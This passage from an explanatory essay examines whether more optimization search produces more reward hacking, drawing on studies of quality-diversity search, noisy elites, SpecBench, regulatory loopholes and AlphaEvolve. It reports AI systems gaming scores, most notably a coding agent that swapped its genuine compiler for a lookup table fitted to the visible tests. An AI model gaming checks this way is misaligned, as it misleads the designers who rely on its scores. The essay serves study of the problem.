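Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. Taking the logarithm of the score doesn't help a search that keeps only the top scorer, but a cap does. If every score above 4 counts as 4, the ten exploits tie with about 23 ordinary samples, and a random choice among them picks an ordinary sample 70 per cent of the time. But a cap can also discard real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. Limiting its reward would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses.

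### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to a normal distribution, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to interpret. They also searched for text that would get an unusually high reward, but the best they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model.

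These tests measured the whole score rather than the error alone, although a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error. They also can't rule out rare extremes, because there are far too many possible texts to search.

A reward model's output may stay within a modest range even when it is wrong, but a fault in a program evaluator can let a program report almost any number. Some circle-packing exploits scored above ten billion, which a normal distribution fitted to the ordinary scores would not produce.

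Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the goal value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of goal value, but only solutions with goal values between −1 and 1 have any error at all. Solutions outside that range get accurate scores. The error varies more than the goal value, so the very highest scores nearly all come from the middling group, and selecting harder never raises the average goal value above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the range, so it should be 1.)

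They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues earlier found that optimizing a reward model too hard eventually made responses worse. If so, an evaluator that is accurate for excellent solutions but unreliable for mediocre ones would be dangerous even without enormous errors.

### Unusual behaviours with larger errors

In the robot archives, the spread of errors appears to differ between cells, whereas the examples so far give every cell the same spread. In the early hexapod study, most of the gaits that relied on simulator inaccuracies were in hard-to-reach regions.

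Suppose ten of the 100 cells contain unusual behaviours, for which the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Goal values vary as before. The table compares a quality-diversity search that puts 100 samples in every cell with two objective-driven searches of 10,000 samples each, one confined to ordinary behaviours and the other concentrated on unusual ones.

| Search | Average goal value | Average error |
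|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven, ordinary behaviours only | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Quality-diversity, elites in the 90 ordinary cells | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Quality-diversity, elites in the ten unusual cells | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Objective-driven, unusual behaviours only | 1.2 | 11.0 |

A broad search therefore reaches larger errors than an objective-driven one when something keeps the objective-driven one among ordinary behaviours. An error spread only about 35 per cent larger in the unusual cells than elsewhere is enough for an elite chosen from 100 samples in such a cell to have more error, on average, than the best of 10,000 ordinary samples.

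A stretch of low scores, like the valley in the toy problem, could keep an objective-driven search out of the unusual region. Without one, the search would probably enter, because the best of just 100 unusual samples scores about 7.9, well above the 5.4 from the ordinary region, and the search would breed from it. It can then put its whole budget into the region and reach larger errors than an archive that spreads its effort.

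Pure novelty search also enters the unusual cells, and if it covers behaviours evenly, a tenth of its samples land there. The proxy's errors on those samples still average zero, because the search doesn't select them by score. But among 1,000 such samples the largest error would be about 9.7, which matters if a designer later picks the top scorer.

Filling most of the cells doesn't guarantee that a search has found the worst errors. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to look for errors in models that score the steps of a language model's reasoning. In one test, the researchers knew how severe the error was in every cell, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They then "repaired" each cell that the search had reached and recorded the worst error that remained:

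| Evaluations | Share of cells reached | Worst error left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |

Repairing more than half of the cells barely lowered the worst error, because the search hadn't reached the cells with the most severe errors. The test also assumed perfect repairs, but a designer who closes one loophole may leave a similar one open in the same cell.

### Elites that were lucky once

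Some of the error in a score can be luck. A simulated robot may start each attempt with its joints in slightly different positions, and a controller that gets a favourable start scores above its average. MAP-Elites doesn't re-run its elites, so a lucky controller can keep its cell.

Running a solution again shows how much of its score came from luck. If all the error in the 10,000-sample example were luck, re-running the 100 elites would lower their average score from 3.5 to 1.8. Re-running doesn't expose a loophole, because an exploit can score just as well the second time.

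In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) found that a solution's recorded score can be far from its usual performance. They evolved controllers for four simulated robots, with a million evaluations per run and one test per controller. The best MAP-Elites controller in the archive for a one-legged hopper scored 2,648, above the 2,500 that counts as having learned to move properly. But when the researchers watched it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over.

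They then re-ran every elite ten times. The table shows the results for MAP-Elites, averaged over five archives per robot. The recorded averages are calculated from the archives' total scores.

| Robot | Average recorded score | Average fall when re-run | Fall as a share of the recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | About 740 | 109 | 15% |
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | About 1,280 | 339 | 26% |
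| One-legged hopper | About 1,470 | 509 | 35% |
| Two-legged walker | About 370 | 186 | 50% |

Another archive method, which improves solutions by estimating the direction in which the score rises, did worse than plain MAP-Elites on the half-cheetah and the hopper, losing over 600 points per elite when its elites were re-run. On the other two robots, its elites scored slightly better than they had originally.

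Luck can affect the behaviour descriptor as well as the score. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added random noise to both in three tasks, including controlling a six-legged robot. When they re-measured the MAP-Elites archives, fewer than 20 per cent of the elites were in the right cell.

Much of this may be due to the size of the cells. If a descriptor runs from 0 to 1 in each of two directions and the grid is 100 by 100, each cell is 0.01 wide, which is also the standard deviation of the noise used in the experiments. The noise would then put about 86 per cent of solutions in the wrong cell, even without any selection for luck. Whatever the cause, a designer auditing the archive will find it harder to recognize an exploit listed under the wrong behaviour, and a cell that looks full may contain no solution that reliably shows the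 behaviour it is labelled with.

Flageat and Cully's remedy, Deep Grid, stores up to 50 solutions in each cell. A new solution replaces one of them at random, regardless of score, but better-scoring solutions are more likely to become parents. A solution that reached the cell by luck tends to produce offspring that land in other cells, so its lineage gradually disappears from the cell. With Deep Grid, only about 20 per cent of the cells were wrong.

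One method re-measured elites when a new solution challenged them but never moved them to another cell. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites because good solutions in the wrong cells became very hard to displace.

### Why improving a solution can select for luck

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compared recorded archives with "corrected" ones. To build the corrected archives, Flageat and Cully re-ran every elite 512 times, took the median score and descriptor, and sorted the elites again. The four tasks were a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a walker and the four-legged ant.

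MAP-Elites overstated its archive's total score more than any other method designed for noisy tasks. A simple baseline that generated random solutions throughout and kept the best in each cell overstated its total less than MAP-Elites did on every task except the ant. On the walker, the baseline's corrected total was also higher, so the extra search MAP-Elites did to improve its elites produced a worse archive than random generation.

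Flageat and Cully's explanation is that MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of stored solutions until one gets lucky. The formula at the start of this section gives the same result. Near-copies have nearly equal goal values, but luck varies as much among them as among unrelated solutions. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for goal values and 1 for luck, about 99 per cent of the winner's lead comes from luck. The same should happen in any converged population, including an objective-driven one.

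MAP-Elites also tends to favour solutions whose behaviour varies a lot between runs. Such a solution can be placed in several cells, which gives it and its descendants more chances to survive. An exploit that works only occasionally could therefore stay in an archive even if its average score is poor.

Testing every new solution several times performed surprisingly badly. Flageat and Cully suspect that it removes early controllers that work only now and then but could lead to reliable ones. Re-testing the solutions already in the archive worked better. On the ant, the hardest of the four tasks, two methods that did this beat all the others. The *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) also re-tests stored solutions, using 32 of every 128 evaluations for this and the other 96 for new solutions.

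Pushing search harder towards high scores doesn't always produce elites whose scores owe more to luck. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) studied a version of MAP-Elites in which a neural network learns to predict how well actions will turn out. The algorithm creates half of its new controllers by ordinary mutation and crossover, and the other half by adjusting a stored controller in the direction that the network predicts will raise its score.

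They used the same four robots as Tjanaka and colleagues and re-ran each elite 50 times. Every method's archive lost some of its recorded score, but this version lost a smaller share than plain MAP-Elites on three of the four robots. Its best controllers lost less than 20 per cent of their score on every robot. This is probably because the network learns from many past runs, with noise added to the actions during training, and so guides the search towards controllers that work reliably, while mutation guided by single scores lacks this protection.

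Deep Grid did poorly in this study and sometimes lost more than MAP-Elites. It assumes that solutions in the same cell are similar, but each controller had around 20,000 numbers, so two controllers with the same foot contact could be very different.

### CMA-ES and random search on fresh runs

Metoyer's reward search allows a small comparison between a search guided by scores and one that uses them only at the end. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the ones that scored best. Random search drew its candidates independently from the same range of settings. Each method tried 120 candidate rewards.

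Each candidate reward's score was the average success rate of agents while they trained with it, over three runs on each of two tasks. The three best candidates from each method then got ten new runs on each task.

| Finalist | Score in the search | Score in fresh runs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, candidate 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES, candidate 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
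| CMA-ES, candidate 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search, candidate 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search, candidate 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search, candidate 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. The model predicts the falls because CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates around earlier winners, so luck should account for much of the difference between those candidates.

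The model doesn't predict the rises, because the best three of 120 random candidates should also have been somewhat lucky. Metoyer suggests that the fresh runs may have used easier random seeds (the numbers that determine each run's chance events) and adds that differences between computers contributed some noise. Neither explanation has been tested.

Six finalists from one run of each method are also very little evidence. Candidates 92 and 94 shared their seeds because they belonged to the same CMA-ES generation, so one favourable set of seeds could have raised both scores. Metoyer noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and doesn't use it to rank the methods.

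A later test weakens the contrast further. For each method, Metoyer took the finalist that had done best in the fresh runs and used it to train 20 more agents on each task. The CMA-ES reward averaged 0.593, almost the same as in the previous test. The random-search reward fell from 0.632 to 0.581, which was below its original search score and slightly below the CMA-ES reward.

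## Whether more search means more gaming or different gaming

The argument that more search means more gaming has four premises:

1. More search samples more exploits.
2. Some of these exploits score higher than any honest solution the search can reach.
3. Selection keeps the exploits.
4. Nobody removes them before the designer uses the result.

If all four hold, a designer who searches harder is more likely to end up with an exploit. Language models trained on imperfect rewards seem to fit the argument. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the proxy score keeps rising under heavy optimization while actual quality stalls and then falls, whether the optimization is done by training or by picking the best of many outputs.

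### Testing the premises

Running a search longer can't lower the number of exploits it has sampled, because the longer run contains the shorter one, though the extra steps may add nothing once the population has converged. Designers can also search more by enlarging the population, but this can steer the search away from an exploit, as it would on TrapZeros if the string of all ones were the exploit.

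*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of extra runs and extra steps separately, using forty runs of 200 steps for each method and task. On transaction scheduling, two of AdaEvolve's forty runs produced the exploit that schedules only 3 of 300 transactions. A researcher who did only one of those runs would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing this exploit, rising to 15 per cent with three runs and 76 per cent with twenty. Extra steps hardly mattered, because AdaEvolve's expected best score stopped rising after about 40 steps. In this case, more search meant more gaming only when the extra search came from separate runs.

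An honest solution may score as well as an exploit, so the exploit won't necessarily win. Many scores have a maximum that honest solutions can reach, such as passing every test, and then an exploit can at best tie. Where there is no maximum, extra search in the score-plus-error model can raise the goal value along with the error, as long as huge errors are rare enough. But the search may not find a top-scoring honest solution, and an exploit may be much easier to build.

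*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and edits code, had to build a compiler for the C programming language. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the tests it could see. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. Its new program only looked up answers in that table, and passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

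The search software returned the lookup table because it had a higher visible score than the programs that didn't game the score. A diversity-driven search might have kept both, but a designer who took the top scorer would still have received the lookup table.

People also remove exploits, but only those they notice. If a check independently catches each exploit nine times in ten, a search that finds one exploit has a 10 per cent chance of getting it past the check. A search that finds ten different exploits has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one past. More search therefore makes the check more likely to miss an exploit, unless the designer keeps improving it.

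### Two rival accounts

One rival account holds that the kind of search affects which exploits appear more than it affects how many appear. Objective-driven search finds exploits it can reach through steadily rising scores. Diversity-driven search can also pass through low-scoring solutions to reach an exploit, but it spends less effort refining any one solution. With a fixed budget, each therefore finds some exploits that the other misses.

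*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) supports this account with a small worked example comparing three ways of raising a language model's score: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. Moving the fault in the scoring changes which behaviour each method favours. Wahi also argues that knowing how far each method can move a model from its original behaviour isn't enough to rank the methods by how easily they game a score.

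The *NHL 26* experiment counts against this account, because the diverse search found both strategies that the ordinary restarts found, plus eight more. That looks like more gaming rather than different gaming. But a broader search doesn't always find more, since novelty search found fewer faults in the taxi controller than random testing did.

The other rival account is that broad search reduces gaming in the results people use, because it exposes exploits early enough for designers to close the loopholes. An exploit in a trial run does no harm if nobody uses the result. If each trial run revealed half of the remaining loopholes and the designer closed them all, three runs would reduce eight loopholes to one. The weakness is that the designer has to recognize each exploit and repair the score without opening another loophole. Even imperfect repairs could help if they removed the exploits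 that the final search was most likely to find.

The three accounts make different predictions:

| Test | More gaming | Different gaming | Early exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one method a bigger budget and repair nothing | Exploits win more often | Depends on where the loopholes lie | Exploits may win more often |
| Give several methods the same budget | The strongest optimizer games most on every task | The ranking changes from task to task | Broader methods reveal more loopholes |
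| Close the loopholes found in trial runs, then search again | The search finds others and games about as much | Helps most against the method that found them | Gaming falls, and falls most after broad trials |

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* provides evidence on the first two tests. It consists of 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run a visible set of tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A hidden set combines the same features as a real user would. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test may require both in one query. The researchers measure gaming by

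gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every task has a reference program that passes both sets, so a fully correct solution has no gap.

Zhao and colleagues combined several coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of programs and expands the most promising one. Linear repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program at a time but keeps the version with the best visible score. None rewards novelty, so the experiment compares different forms of objective-driven search.

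Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, but their gaps differed:

| Agent | Effect of the search strategy |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gap of about 43 to 48 points with all three |
| Codex | Largest gap with Autoresearch, best hidden score with AIDE |
| OpenCode | Largest gap with AIDE, better hidden scores with the other two |

The ranking of strategies changed with the agent, which fits the "different gaming" account better than a fixed order from weak to strong. With Claude Code, Linear's gap was about as large as the others, even though Linear doesn't choose among finished programs, so that choice doesn't seem to be the main problem. The agent was probably writing code to suit the visible tests at every step.

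More steps didn't reliably close the gap. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the gap stayed above zero throughout the search for all three strategies. It rose late in the search with Codex and Claude Code, and stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The worst cases, measured by the gap that one run in ten exceeded, often became more severe.

An earlier study by the same researchers found a steeper rise. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The public score measured the speed of each program on its own, and the private score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a better public score exceeded the share with a better private score by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

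That increase may include real improvements. A program can be faster but account for so little of the training time that the whole run doesn't speed up. This would count as reward hacking in the study. As the search improved more programs, both these cases and actual exploits would become more common.

### Unfinished work or gaming

*SpecBench* has the same problem, because a program can fail hidden tests simply by being unfinished. Suppose each database feature works correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a hidden test needs three features to work together. If failures are independent, the program passes 90 per cent of the visible single-feature tests but only 73 per cent of the hidden ones. This 17-point gap would appear even if nobody tuned the program to the visible tests.

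In *SpecBench*, weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, although they passed nearly as many visible tests as stronger models. This suggests that the gap does not mainly measure skill at finding exploits, since stronger models should then have had the larger gaps. The researchers inspected programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

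Another comparison is a compiler that Claude built under human supervision, outside the benchmark. Its makers had tested it against a large standard collection of C programs, not the *SpecBench* tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted faulty programs that a compiler should reject. Neither the standard collection nor the visible tests had checked for this.

A defender of the measure can reply that proxy error doesn't depend on intent. Karl Sims's falling creatures didn't intend to cheat either. If a database passes every visible test but can't answer ordinary queries, its score misleads a designer who trusts it, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues also stress that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification.

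The cause of the gap still matters for predicting what more search will do, because better models can finish incomplete work but may also be better at finding exploits. A widening gap also doesn't show that a program is getting worse. If extra steps raise the visible score from 60 to 100 per cent and the hidden score from 40 to 60, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 points while the program improves. *SpecBench* therefore shows that more search often leaves a score misleading, but it is weaker evidence that more search produces more exploits.

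Task size had a clearer effect. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Larger programs are harder to write correctly, so the search is more likely to end with one that passes only the visible tests.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning as loophole finders

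Counting loopholes directly avoids the problem of unfinished work. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules in areas such as finance and health care. A language model writes a plan that must comply with the written rules. A second model identifies the actions in the plan and scores the outcome.

For 32 of the rule sets, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then counted how many of those loopholes each method rediscovered. Another 20 rule sets have planted loopholes in realistic settings, and the last 20 have the same loopholes in invented worlds.

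The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that don't change the model's weights. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, uses a language model to combine and alter text into new candidates. "Repeated prompting" shows the model a growing list of banned exploits and prompts it again, while "one large sample" makes all its attempts at once without feedback. All four had the same number of attempts. The table shows the share of known loopholes each found.

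| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolution | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| One large sample | 54% | 44% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning led on real regulations but not on planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that the planted sets contain few exploitable areas, so a search soon runs out of new loopholes. This could explain a tie, but not why evolution and a single large sample both did better than reinforcement learning in the invented worlds. Chance may have contributed, since each planted group had only 20 rule sets.

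The changing order is evidence against the idea that the strongest optimizer finds the most loopholes everywhere. It doesn't show that the methods found different loopholes, because two methods with the same percentage could have found the same ones. Evolution's plans were more severe on average, but a language-model judge rated them less specific and less feasible, and the researchers suspect that many relied on invented details.

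Matching plans to loopholes also involves judgement. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases. But a single plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten known loopholes, so a high percentage may come from one broad plan. The plans found through reinforcement learning may also be based on published accounts of the real loopholes, which the model could have read in its original training. The other methods used the same model, so this wouldn't by itself explain why their results differed from those of reinforcement learning.

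One result supports the idea that wider sampling finds more loopholes. On three of the real rule sets, reinforcement learning found 70 per cent of the loopholes, but only 57 per cent when the model's outputs were less random. The model then produced less varied plans, so it had fewer chances to find a loophole.

### Do evolution strategies game less?

The claim that evolution games rewards less than reinforcement learning comes from Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. An *evolution strategy* tunes a language model by making slightly altered copies, scoring each one and moving the model's weights towards the changes that scored well:

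new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zₙ × εₙ)

Here εₙ is the random change in copy *n*, Zₙ is the copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers used 30 copies at a time. The method keeps one model rather than a varied population and selects only for a higher score, so it is a form of objective-driven search. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about diversity-driven search.

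The experiment trained a model to answer concisely, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. Training used two prompts, testing used eight, and each setting had four runs. The comparison method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The average rewards leave out runs that gamed the score.

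| Method | Drift penalty | Average reward | Some runs gamed the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | No |
| Evolution strategy, smaller changes | None | 0.889 | No |
| Evolution strategy, larger changes | None | 0.919 | No |

The exploits were short strings of meaningless symbols. GRPO produced them only when the penalty was small or absent, while the evolution strategy avoided them without any penalty. This gives the evolution strategy a practical advantage, since a designer may not know how large a penalty to set, but GRPO scored about as well with a suitable penalty.

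The evidence is thin. If the evolution strategy gamed the reward in one run out of five, all eight runs would be clean about 17 per cent of the time. The test also involved only one model and one kind of exploit. A correct answer of the right length already earned the highest reward, so the nonsense could only tie with it, and the experiment doesn't show what the evolution strategy would do if an exploit scored higher than every honest answer.

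Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning makes random choices at every word, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol, whereas the evolution strategy makes random changes to the weights. The evolution strategy also improves the average score of a neighbourhood of similar models, so an exploit that works in only a few of them gains little.

In a made-up example, an exploit scores 100 when it works and nothing when it fails, while an honest solution scores 80 in every copy. The exploit averages 30 and loses to the honest solution if it works in 30 per cent of the altered copies, but averages 90 and wins if it works in 90 per cent. By this reasoning, evolution strategies should avoid fragile exploits but still find sturdy ones, which would change the kind of gaming rather than reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanisms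 need further study.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution strategies and GRPO also leave models with different ranges of answers. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems and checked whether at least one of several attempts was correct. After training on easier problems, GRPO models did worse than the original model with both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved the average result for both numbers of attempts, although GRPO gained more on a single attempt. The study did not measure exploits, but a model that keeps a wider range of correct answers may also keep a wider range of ways to game a score.

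### Closing loopholes between runs

Users of AlphaEvolve already work much as the exposure account recommends. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems and saw a "cheating phenomenon". Some exploits arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points. For example, an evaluator checking that a function is never negative might test a thousand points and miss a dip below zero between two of them. Other exploits relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. The researchers conclude that such searches need carefully designed evaluators.

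*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes eleven mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments over three months. To catch exploits before a long run, they could test their code on a small scale, and a language model checked each set-up for kinds of reward hacking that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before.

New exploits still appeared during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users often started with a short exploratory run, watched how it developed, and restarted with a modified setup before starting a search of several days.

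Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recommend a similar routine. They ran a small AlphaEvolve search, compared its results with measures it hadn't optimized, fixed the problems and then ran a larger search. Surprising failures were common. In one early case, the score counted a missing response as a success, and the search found inputs that crashed the system under test. Counting missing responses as failures mitigated the problem.

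These reports show that trial runs expose loopholes that designers can close. They don't compare the final results with those of users who skipped the trials, so they can't show how much the trials reduced gaming. The trials were also short and not especially diverse. The *NHL 26* experiment is better evidence that breadth exposes more loopholes, but it didn't test whether repairs made the game harder to exploit.

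Repairs can fail even when designers know about an exploit. In the cache-eviction runs, the same kind of deletion won again after the researchers had described adding a check. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. In their earlier study, they had agents review their own searches for reward hacking. On the graphics-processor tasks, two versions of this review cut the share of hacked tasks from 78.5 per cent to about 60 per cent, while two others didn't help. But one of the two successful versions raised the share from 44 to 65 per cent on a set of algorithm problems.

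Liu and colleagues tested repeated repairs more directly. After each round of training, their software turned every successful exploit into a new rule, and plans that broke the rule earned nothing. They extended training on five rule sets from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes to the end, often by adapting the same trick to comply with the new wording. But most of the highest scores came early, and many later exploits scored poorly. The repairs may have made exploits less rewarding without eliminating them. Many of the automatic rules addressed only the visible way of earning points and left the underlying loophole open, so expert repairs might have worked better.

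How easily people can remove an exploit also depends on where the search stores it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, with GEPA, an evolutionary method that rewrites the model's instructions. In one task, half the questions hinted at a wrong answer, and following the hint earned the reward. Among models that often gamed the reward, GEPA's instructions described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning the reinforcement-learning models wrote before answering.

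The researchers then had a language model delete the passages in the instructions that described the exploit. The proxy score fell, but performance on the intended task improved and the model gamed the reward less. Reinforcement learning leaves no such passage to delete. However, the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing, which makes them harder to spot after reinforcement learning. They also told the language model doing the deleting which exploit to remove. In most of the GEPA runs, they had asked the search to look for exploits, so the results don't show how often an ordinary search of this kind would find one.
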